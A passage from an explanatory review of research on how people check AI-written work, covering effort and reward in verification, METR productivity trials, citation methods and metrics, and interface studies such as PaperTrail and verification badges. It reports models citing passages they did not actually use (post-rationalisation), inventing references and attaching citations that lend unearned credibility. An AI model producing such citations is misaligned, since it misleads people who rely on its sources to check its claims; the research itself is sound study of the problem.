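The last experiment measured how much people would give up for an explanation. The 76 participants chose repeatedly between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller sum for one that also came with an explanation. The smaller sum changed after each choice until participants valued the two options about equally. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. In the experiment, 19 credits were worth 1.9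 cents.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that effort and reward affect how often people accept wrong answers. They are weaker evidence that people consciously weigh effort against reward, since someone who tires of large mazes would behave in much the same way. The explanations were also much easier to judge than the passage linked to claim 7, because every wrong path visibly crossed a wall.

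In an earlier version of the research that was closer to office work, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people questions about Wikipedia text and highlighted the answer for some participants. The text was one paragraph long in the easy task and five in the hard one. They stopped the study early because the effect did not appear to be large. Many participants wrote that they had skimmed or searched the text, and the researchers concluded that five paragraphs had not been hard enough. Highlighting may likewise help an analyst little with a one-page source and much more with a 200-page report.

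When time is short, even a helpful explanation can take too long to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations for individual patients. They asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation, which would help them estimate *p* without checking every case.

### Whether AI saves time on a whole task

An AI system saves time only if prompting, waiting, checking and repairing together take less time than doing the work by hand. Suppose the analyst would need four hours to write the bus briefing herself. With the AI system, she spends 10 minutes on the request, 6 on the linked checks, 60 looking through the reports for omissions and 15 on repairs. That makes 91 minutes, so she saves about two and a half hours. If she has to search PDFs for every claim, the total is 157 minutes.

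She could also skip all the checks and finish in 10 minutes. This appears to save the most time, but at the same error rate, the expected loss from the 12 claims is 36 minutes, and any omissions would add to it. Timing her work only until she signs would leave out both losses.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent.

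In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 per cent waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's outputs, and most said they made major changes to its code. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleaning up would take about 11 minutes, less than the 19 extra minutes. But METR counted testing and debugging separately, and some of that time probably also went on checking the AI's code.

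The developers were also quick without AI. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew better. METR noted that the results were consistent with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code, where the work takes longer to do by hand.

The 19 per cent figure is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

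METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to report how long each task had taken.

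Self-reports suggest much larger savings. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. This may be partly because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not very important.

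The respondents were not a representative sample, and the first trial had shown that such impressions can differ widely from measured times. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest value estimates of any group surveyed. METR also asked how people review AI work but has not yet analysed the answers.

Researchers can also use transcripts of coding sessions to estimate the savings. METR (2026) analysed one month of sessions by seven of its own technical staff and warned that the method probably overstates the total gain, because transcripts leave out the work that people do without AI. The method also uses a typical experienced engineer as the baseline, although people usually work on tasks they specialise in and would do them faster than that engineer.

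### Checking work that falls on colleagues

A developer can save time by using AI while a colleague spends more time reviewing the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, discusses usage data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed code change all grew several times faster than those gains. The figures come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work and so benefits if companies worry about this problem. The data are also observational, so review time could have grown for other reasons, such as larger teams.

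Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, combined surveys with administrative records of Danish workers and found that AI chatbots saved users an average of 3 per cent of their time and also created new job tasks. A later version of the paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, describes these tasks as drafting content, reviewing AI outputs and integrating AI into workflows. In workplaces where employers encouraged AI use, provided tools and offered training, one in five users took on such tasks. That figure covers all three kinds of task, so the share who took on reviewing may be lower.

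A lot of checking never becomes an official task. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate student workers at an American university, 35 of whom used language models. They describe a cycle in which the model makes a noticeable mistake, and the user adopts a safeguard against it and then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk, until the next failure starts the cycle again. They call this effort "invisible labor" because usage logs do not record it, and an employer who relied on those logs would underestimate how much work the tool takes to use.

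### When the work reaches clients

An error can cause a much greater loss once a document leaves the organisation. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers from 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. They found that most of the difficulty lay in making a draft defensible enough to send to a client, which they call *release work*, and rarely in the drafting itself. The workers were using early tools, as the interviews took place between July and October 2023, but clients today may still ask where a figure came from.

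The workers reported saving time. A financial consultant said that jobs that normally took two hours took 30 to 40 minutes with AI, though this was one person's estimate and the researchers did not time the work. In the same interviews, workers also described checking and repairing AI output, including rewriting text that sounded robotic and correcting answers that did not fit local institutions. Some stopped using AI for a particular purpose when the repairs took more effort than the output was worth.

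Checking was often too specialised for the person who wrote the draft. At a Kenyan law firm, a partner told staff to treat AI output only as a starting point and to return to the legislation. The firm's librarian checked with the official gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had changed the law. A trainer in the power sector warned against using AI outside one's own expertise, because "you cannot review it, you cannot check". For someone without the relevant expertise, *d* in the decision rule is close to zero, so a check is not worth making however little time it takes.

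Missing sources made checking more work even when the answer was plausible. A sales and marketing lead clicked on the links ChatGPT supplied and kept reaching error pages. The answer did not seem wrong, but the lead had to research the subject again to find references to support it.

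## How source links are made and how they fail

The sales and marketing lead who clicked through to error pages could see that those links were bad. But a link can also open a real document that doesn't support the claim, and then the reader has to read the document to find out. The likely faults depend partly on how the system attached its sources.

### Three ways to attach a source

In many systems, the language model adds citations as it writes. It receives the question, a few numbered passages found by a search, and an instruction to mark each sentence with the number of the passage that supports it. The model generates these markers in the same way as the words around them, without checking them against the passages. It also cannot cite a passage that the search missed, and small models often leave the markers out. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six models in *Cited but Unused*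 and found that the two smallest cited a source for at most about half of their claims, while the four larger ones did so for at least about nine in ten.

Other systems look for support after the text is written. A second process takes the draft and a collection of documents, searches the documents for each claim, and adds a link to the best-matching passage without changing the draft's wording. Some versions also flag claims for which they found nothing. The weakness is that the search looks for passages that agree with the finished sentence. For claim 7 in the bus briefing, it would find the sentence with "30 per cent", but nothing would prompt it to look for the description of the trial. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a variant that uses signals inside the model to trace a finished answer to its sources, which gives finer detail but takes more computing.

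In the third method, the system first selects passages or exact quotations that bear on the question, then writes each sentence from one or a few of them, so every sentence starts with a known source. The selection can fail, for example if the system leaves out the passage on battery replacement or cuts a quotation off before its qualification. The system can also make errors when rewriting, such as dropping "in a two-year trial of new buses" from the sentence. Printing the quotations unchanged avoids rewriting errors, but the head of department would get a list of extracts instead of a briefing.

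*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of this research, found that 58 per cent of the approaches that use outside sources search before writing and 18 per cent search afterwards. The first group covers both models that cite as they write and systems that select their passages before writing.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources while writing an answer with adding citations afterwards, mostly using one small, eight-billion-parameter model. On fact-checking claims, citing while writing scored higher for the correctness of citations (94 per cent against 75) but included fewer of the expected sources (27 per cent against 74). On open questions, citing afterwards did better on both measures. The paper defines some of its measures in nearly the same words although their values differ widely, so the scores are more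 useful as rankings than as error rates. The largest improvement came from giving the model retrieved documents, whichever way it cited them.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well an answer cites its sources. *Citation recall* is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claim. To judge support, an assessor puts "according to the cited pages" in front of the claim and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence.

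The bus briefing has 12 claims and 12 links. Suppose every passage fully supports its claim except the one linked to claim 7, which supports it only in part. Recall is then 11 out of 12, or 92 per cent. Precision is the same because each claim has exactly one link.

Precision and recall differ when the number of links changes. If the system linked all four reports to every claim, there would be 48 links. Recall would still be 92 per cent, but if only one report supports each of the 11 sound claims, precision would fall to 11 out of 48, or 23 per cent. The analyst might have to open four reports to find the one she needs. If the system instead kept only its highest-confidence link, and that link was correct, precision would be 100 per cent and recall 8 per cent.

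A briefing could score 100 per cent on both measures and still mislead the head of department, because neither covers findings that the briefing omits or errors in the reports themselves.

Liu and colleagues measured four AI search engines in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of sentences (recall), and 74.5 per cent of citations supported their sentence (precision). Those figures are now out of date, but the study also found that engines whose answers people rated as more useful tended to have lower precision. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. The study covered only four engines, so this is a hypothesis to test on newer systems. Comparisons over time also need care, because later papers define these terms differently. Saxena and colleagues, for example,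 define recall as the share of a list of expected citations that the system found.

### Why a supporting passage may not be the source

A model can write a claim from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that such a citation gives an answer credibility it hasn't earned. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this practice *post-rationalisation*. Up to 57 per cent of citations in their experiment were unfaithful.

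In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

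The planted words drew the citation away for 9 to 15 per cent of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent in a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points. These rates measure how easily a few matching words can redirect a citation. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be different, because ordinary passages contain no planted words.

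Tests that plant words in a source can also overstate how much those words affect citations. In one version, 79 to 90 per cent of answers cited the passage with the planted words, but in every case the model had already cited that passage for another sentence before the researchers changed it. Khan and Bhuyan found this by comparing each result with a run without planted words, which the original experiment lacked.

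Abbas and colleagues tested whether models answered from the retrieved passages or from memory. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the model again. If the model gave the altered fact, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. The six models relied on memory for between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims that gave a clear result. The rate depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For the largest model, it was 8.5 per cent when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6 per cent when it was more than a century off.

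The four larger models attached citations to between 89 and 100 per cent of the claims they made from memory, even though the cited passages stated a different date. A standard automatic test of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying these claims. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model gave the false date but added that the source seemed to be wrong, which would help a reader more than a citation alone. All six models were small and openly available, so the rates may not apply to commercial products.

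An unfaithful link, one that doesn't show how the model arrived at a claim, can still be good enough for checking that single claim. But it misleads an analyst who assumes the claim came from the linked source. Suppose the department replaces one of the four reports with a new edition that corrects a figure. A briefing that drew on the report would change, but a model working from memory might repeat the old figure and cite the new edition for it.

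### Sources that do not exist

A model that has no documents to work from can invent a source. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models, nearly all released in 2025, for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science. Depending on the model, between 14 and 95 per cent of the references were invalid, and manual checks suggested that nearly all of these were fabricated. The invalid share rose from 28 per cent for references dated 2000 to 99 per cent for those dated 2025.

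The models had to supply 10, 20 or 30 references at a time on a broad field, a request few people would make. Switching on online search made no consistent difference, but the researchers used the models through an intermediary service that may not have run the search tools that the companies' own products use. The results are therefore better evidence about models recalling references from memory than about systems that link to documents they have retrieved.

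Invalid references are much rarer in published papers. Xu and colleagues extracted 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers that appeared at eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their software checked the titles against bibliographic databases and web searches and flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking the flagged citations by hand and found that more than half were valid. The rest included 490 websites and other non-academic sources and 739 invalid citations, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had errors such as a wrong title.

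About one citation in 3,000 was invalid, but the invalid ones were spread over 604 papers, or 1.07 per cent of the total. The share of papers affected averaged 0.89 per cent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 per cent in 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools but does not prove that they caused the rise. People also copy mistakes from one another. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers and may have come from the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers. The software compared only titles, so the count leaves out citations of real papers that do not support the claims they are cited for.

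The same researchers surveyed authors and reviewers about their habits and analysed 94 responses. Of the respondents, 41.5 per cent said they pasted ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 said they had cited papers that an AI suggested without reading them. Only 30 people answered as reviewers, and 23 of them did not check references thoroughly. These percentages are rough because the researchers recruited respondents through social media and emails to conference authors and committee members, and because people may understate careless habits. About 70 per cent of respondents strongly supported automatic reference checks at submission, which would catch invented titles but not misread sources.

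### Real sources that do not settle the claim

Claim 7 cites a real report that doesn't support it. Two librarians checked answers for this fault in a study by Saxena and colleagues. At least one claim lacked adequate support from its cited source in 22 per cent of answers when the system added citations after writing the answer, and in 31 per cent when the model cited as it wrote. The error rate per claim would be lower, because one unsupported claim was enough to fail an answer. In medicine, an evaluation by Wu and colleagues (2025) suggests that 30 to 50 per cent of individual statements may lack adequate support.

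A link can also lead to the right document but be too coarse to use. If claim 7 linked only to the front page of a 200-page report, the analyst wouldn't have to find the report but would still have to search it for the passage. Long extracts cause the same problem. In one experiment on restaurant data, a search returned 106 table rows when only one mattered.

Some claims draw on several sources. Liu and colleagues use the example "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels", where one page covers the heart and another covers cholesterol. The two pages support the whole sentence only when taken together, so both links count towards precision. If claim 3 in the briefing had two such links, the briefing would have 13 links and 12 of them would count. A system that allows only one link per sentence, as in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, would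 show the analyst half the evidence.

Merging is riskier when the system adds a step of its own. Suppose one report gives the maintenance saving per bus, another gives the fleet size, and the briefing multiplies them to get a total saving for the city. Both links lead to accurate figures, but neither report contains the total. The analyst has to check that both figures refer to the same kind of bus and the same year, and neither link leads to a passage that confirms this.

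Finally, a source can support a claim but still be a poor basis for it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports many such errors. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories that the BBC had published the same day in six languages. Accuracy ranged from 69 to 96 per cent. On a later day, they also asked questions without answer options, and accuracy on those was about 16 percentage points lower.

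In 39 per cent of the errors, the chatbots found no sufficiently relevant source. In another 33 per cent, they found a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indian sailors make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant seafarers, while English-language sources gave 10 to 12 per cent. A chatbot that answered from the English sources could cite them accurately and still get the question wrong. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

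Chatbots that cited sources more often were not clearly more accurate. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 98 per cent of its answers but ranked fifth out of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 85 per cent of answers, and ranked third. Across the six chatbots, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.54). With so few systems, only a near-perfect match between the two rankings would have been significant, so the result doesn't rule out a relationship. Suzgun and colleagues also did not measure how many of the citations supported the answers.

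### Finding a passage that is enough

Coarse links cause a lot of work in large document collections. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists who use a language model to extract from police records the names of officers who used force. A single record can run to 35 pages, and the project has more than 3,500 cases. The journalists often read the whole record to confirm a name.

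The researchers built BLIP, a program that searches for a small part of the text that is enough to produce the same answer. It tests each candidate by giving the same model the same question with only that part of the text. If the answer is equivalent to the original, the part is sufficient. BLIP stops when removing any single sentence would change the answer.

Testing every combination of sentences would take too long, so BLIP works in two stages. It first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how similar they are to the question and answer. It tries the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model reproduces the answer. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search, which finds the number of blocks needed in fewer steps.

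In the second stage, BLIP removes sentences from the remaining text, starting at the end. If removing one sentence doesn't change the answer, it tries to remove the next two, then four. When a removal changes the answer, it puts those sentences back and returns to removing one at a time. It repeats the whole pass until it can't remove any more sentences without changing the answer. For short extracts, it removes one sentence at a time throughout.

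| Method | Share of answers reproduced | Share of the text returned |
|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 49–78% | 10% |
| Asking GPT-4o to name the sentences | 65–79% | Varies |
| BLIP | 100% | 3–11% |

The table gives the range over five sets of 500 questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, legal contracts and medical texts. Finding the extract cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question and took roughly 4 to 10 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the similarity scores. An organisation that used BLIP for every answer would therefore pay more than twice as much per question as it would for the answer alone.

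BLIP reaches 100 per cent by design because it keeps only text that reproduces the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the model misread the police record, BLIP would return the sentences that lead the model to the same wrong name, though a journalist reading them might notice the mistake. The guarantee also relies on a language model to judge whether differently worded answers are equivalent, and such models were right about 94 per cent of the time in a separate test. In experiments on tables where Lin and colleagues knew which rows held the answer, BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96 to 100 per cent of questions.

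Text that is enough for a model to reproduce its answer may not be enough for a person to check it. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so a model given only the number 3 would return the same average, but a person could not check the calculation from it. A model that learned an answer in training might also reproduce it when given an irrelevant sentence. A very short extract can also leave out context that a checker needs. If the analyst asked how much electric buses save on maintenance, BLIP might keep the sentence with the 30 per cent figure and delete the description of new buses on flat routes, because the model gives the same answer without it.

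Eight people tried BLIP's extracts on questions about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. They judged that an extract contained the right amount of information 82 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for passages chosen by a similarity search. For the extracts, this figure ranged from 63 per cent for the financial document to 100 per cent for the legal one. Participants rated the extracts 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the passages 3.1. Without any extract, they typically ran about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches.

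These ratings come from a small group, and the researchers did not report how many wrong answers participants caught or how long they took. Some participants wanted more context. One extract listed a man as both the involved officer and the reporting officer, which left it unclear whether he had used force. The researchers suggest letting readers expand or shorten an extract. The analyst could then restore the description of the trial before accepting claim 7.

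## How sources are displayed and whether readers use them

A short extract that settles a claim helps only if readers look at it. Whether they do depends partly on where the interface displays the source, how much of it they can see and how many steps they need to reach the passage.

### From the claim to the passage

*Placement* is the position of the source on the screen. A marker inside the text shows which sentence the source belongs to, but a dozen markers on a page make it harder to read. A list at the end or side keeps the text easy to read, but the analyst has to work out which report goes with claim 7 unless each entry points back to a sentence.

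The *granularity* of a citation link is how much text it covers in the answer and in the source. A link may be attached to a paragraph, a sentence or a single claim in the answer, and it may lead to a whole document, a page or a passage in the source. If one link covers a paragraph with four claims, readers cannot tell which of them the source is meant to support.

The interface can show a preview of the source beside the answer or send the reader to the full page. Some previews contain only a title and a logo, which identify the source but give her nothing to check the answer against. A preview of the relevant sentence is quick to read but, like BLIP's extracts, can leave out context she needs. The full page includes that context, but she has to find it.

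These choices determine how many actions a reader needs to get from a claim to its evidence. If clicking claim 7 opens the passage in a side panel, the analyst needs one action. If the link opens the first page of a PDF, she has to click, open the search box, type "30 per cent", step through the matches and return to her place in the briefing. That is at least five actions per claim, so the briefing's 12 claims take at least 60 actions instead of 12.

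In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) catalogued how nine conversational AI systems displayed their sources in the first week of July 2025. They asked each system 30 questions and collected 1,517 references. All nine systems placed references inside the text. Six also used a sidebar, five a footer and two a header. Readers could click on references in every system, and in seven they could preview one by hovering over it. The number of references per answer ranged from about two in DeepSeek to exactly ten in Claude. Companies often redesign these products, so some of the details will have changed.

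Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed mock-ups of chatbot answers to eight American AI users aged 16 to 29. Participants tended to prefer source details that unfolded within the conversation to those in a pop-up panel. They also liked excerpts, because these showed exactly what the chatbot had taken from the source. But one participant said that if she were in a rush, she would probably not do the extra work of checking.

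### How often readers open the sources

Ouyang and Narechania also asked 12 undergraduates to use all nine systems, study the answers and judge whether they were accurate. The instructions did not mention references. ChatGPT's references drew the most interest, with a hover rate of about 22 per cent and a click rate of about 12 per cent. The students still gave most of the systems average satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5.

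These rates are hard to interpret because Ouyang and Narechania do not say whether the percentages are of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave about 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked on 12 per cent of the references, they opened about one source per answer, which may be enough to check a simple fact. If they clicked on a reference in 12 per cent of the answers, they judged about seven answers in eight without opening a source. The figures are rough either way because there were only 12 students.

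Readers opened sources even less often in ordinary web searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025, about 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the results page. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

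People also clicked on search results less often when there was an overview, on 8 per cent of visits compared with 15 per cent without one. They ended their browsing session on 26 per cent of visits with an overview and 16 per cent of visits without one. Both differences remained when the researchers accounted for the length and wording of the query and for differences between people. The study was observational, so it cannot show that the overviews caused these differences.

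The 1 per cent figure probably leaves out some clicks. Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, and the overviews might have cited different sources by then. They also matched only the first three links in each overview, and on a phone an overview might show no sources until the reader tapped "Show more". But even if the researchers missed four out of five clicks, the true rate would be only 5 per cent.

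Many of these searches, such as looking up the length of a film, were probably too unimportant to justify opening a source. The analyst has more to lose when she signs a briefing, so we can infer little from the Pew data about how often people in her position open sources.

### Checks that leave no click

A reader who doesn't click a source link may still have checked the answer. She may have read the passage in a preview, known the answer already, asked a colleague or looked it up elsewhere. A careful reader has a reason to avoid the supplied link, because the system that wrote the answer also chose the source.

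Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded the checks that readers made outside the chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer that included working links. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could consult any source, and a button opened a Google search for the question. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

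Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools for every question, and 63 never did. More than two-thirds visited such a website at least once, but only 1 per cent of the websites visited came from links in the chatbot's answers. A log of clicks on those links would therefore have shown almost no checking.

Whether someone checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites, and people who thought a question was difficult for the chatbot were more likely to. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

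Visiting more websites did not predict a more accurate final answer either. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict or are easy to misread. One question asked which country had the most forest per person. The correct answer at the time was Suriname. French Guiana has more forest per person, but it is a French territory. Someone who looked up the chatbot's wrong answer could easily find a page that seemed to confirm it.

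Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The difference may therefore reflect what kind of person consults a second AI.

The researchers gave some participants the same answers in a friendlier style, with emojis and emotional language. These participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often, but they were not significantly less likely to check.

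The experiment probably overstates how often people check in everyday use. Most people who opened the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew the researchers were recording their visits. Searching also took only one click. The experiment gives stronger evidence that people differ in their habits and often check without using the supplied links.

### Matching claims to evidence

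Since many readers ignore links, an interface could put the evidence next to each claim. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues built a tool that does this for questions about scientific papers (*PaperTrail*, 2026). It splits the answer and the papers into individual claims, then shows which ones match and which relevant claims the answer leaves out. Ordinary source links cannot show these omissions.

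Before anyone asks a question, PaperTrail uses a language model to list the claims in each paragraph of the papers. Each claim must be a single statement that is faithful to the text, makes sense on its own and can be tested against evidence. For each claim, PaperTrail then finds sentences in the paper with a similar meaning and stores them as evidence, together with the sentences before and after them.

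When a user asks a question, a language model writes an answer from the papers, then splits that answer into claims and evidence in a separate request. The software searches the stored claims for ones similar to the question, and the model selects the most relevant. It then pairs each claim in the answer with a claim from the papers that means the same thing. Finally, the software flags evidence in the answer that differs too much from the evidence selected from the papers. The process took about 90 seconds per question, although the researchers had prepared answers to a set of suggested questions in advance.

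The user sees the document she is editing, the chat and a panel of claims from the papers. Clicking a claim in the answer greys out the surrounding text and highlights the matching claim in the panel. Claims the answer includes appear on teal cards, and those it omits appear on red ones. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

For the bus briefing, a red card could show the missing finding on battery replacement, but only if the model had extracted the finding from the fourth report, selected it as relevant and detected that the briefing left it out.

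Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the extraction step against two existing collections of scientific claims. In this test, precision is the share of extracted claims that closely match one in the collection, and recall is the share of the collection's claims that the tool found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Collection | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciClaimHunt: 50 paragraphs, claims written by a language model | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
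| BioClaimDetect: 50 abstracts, claims marked by people | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The precision scores probably understate the tool's accuracy, because it often splits a sentence into several claims where the collection has only one. When the researchers inspected the unmatched claims from BioClaimDetect, most were valid. Recall matters more for finding omissions, because a claim the tool misses can never appear on a red card. The tool missed 12 per cent of the claims in one collection and 38 per cent in the other. The researchers did not report a similar test of the matching step, which determines whether the user sees a claim as included or omitted.

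### Less trust but no more editing

The researchers then compared PaperTrail with a simpler interface in a study of 26 NASA scientists and engineers. Each participant edited two AI-written texts: a 300-word synthesis of four papers on Mars exploration, and a defence of one of those papers against possible criticism. They used a different interface for each text, in random order, and aimed to spend about 20 minutes on each.

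The simpler interface already showed the source passage when a participant clicked a highlighted sentence. The study therefore compares two ways of displaying evidence and cannot show whether either is better than displaying none.

| Average | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
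| Reliance on the AI's text (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |

With PaperTrail, participants trusted the language model less and found the interface harder to use, but they kept about as much of the AI's text. The paper calls the difference in clicks "marginally significant", but a *p* value of 0.137 is too high to support that.

The reliance score is based on *edit distance*, the smallest number of words that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the AI's draft into the final version. The researchers ignored very common words, divided the number of edits by the length of the longer version and subtracted the result from 1, so a draft with no edits scores 1.

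This score measures how much people edited, but not whether they corrected the errors. Suppose the bus briefing has 150 words, not counting common ones. If the analyst corrects claim 7 by adding "in a trial of new buses on flat routes", she adds five counted words, and her reliance score is 1 − 5/155, or 0.97. A colleague who replaces half the words to improve the style but leaves claim 7 wrong scores 0.5, which counts as relying on the AI much less.

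The score also misses checks that lead to no edits. One participant changed nothing in the text but asked the chatbot several questions to verify its responses. Nobody assessed the quality of the edited texts, so it is unclear whether PaperTrail helped participants correct more errors with the same amount of editing.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several reasons why lower trust did not lead to more editing. Participants may have spent the time learning the interface instead of editing. More than half mentioned a lack of time, and some complained about slow responses. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The lower usability scores also fit this explanation. The 20-minute guideline applied to both interfaces, but PaperTrail users had more to read.

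Participants may also have trusted PaperTrail to warn them of errors and left unflagged text alone. With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model more tended to edit less (trust and reliance correlated at 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. The weaker correlation would make sense if people were responding to the cards and flags, but with 26 participants it could also be due to chance.

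Another suggestion is that PaperTrail increased some people's trust and reduced others', so that opposite effects on editing cancelled out. There is little sign of this in the trust scores, which were about equally spread out with both interfaces (standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.22), but the amount of editing did vary more with PaperTrail (0.29 against 0.21). The study may also have been too small to detect a moderate change.

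The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the PaperTrail study. Some had finished each task in under ten minutes without using the interface's features, some had entered gibberish, and others said that delays had stopped them from engaging with the information. The researchers chose whom to exclude without looking at the main results, which reduces the risk of bias. But employees also rush through reviews and give up on slow tools, so a department that installed PaperTrail would probably see its employees use the evidence less than the remaining 26 participants did.

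### Does a badge prompt a check or replace it?

A verification badge takes even less effort to use, because it summarises checks software has already made. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a sidebar that could report "5/5" claims verified and list the names of the sources. Each of 81 participants read three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing. One text was plain, one had a "Made with AI" banner and one had the sidebar. Some texts were accurate and others were fluent but made up, such as a history of silk set in a fictional dynasty. Participants rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

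| Display | Invented text | Accurate text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Verification sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

With only the plain text, participants could not tell invented texts from accurate ones, and the sidebar helped them a lot. But the researchers had made the sidebars always right, with high scores for accurate texts and none for invented ones, so anyone could judge those texts correctly by copying the sidebar's verdict. The ratings show that people believed the sidebar, but not whether they checked anything themselves. The only invented text with a sidebar was about matcha, so the topic may explain some of the difference.

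Zhang and colleagues also built software to calculate such a score automatically. It searches the web for each claim and gives more weight to results that come from reputable sites and closely match the claim. It lowers the score if the AI contradicts itself when answering the same question five times. The researchers tested it on 200 AI answers that another language model had labelled right or wrong. A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Scores based only on the amount of web evidence were no better than guessing, since many pages can support a popular misconception.

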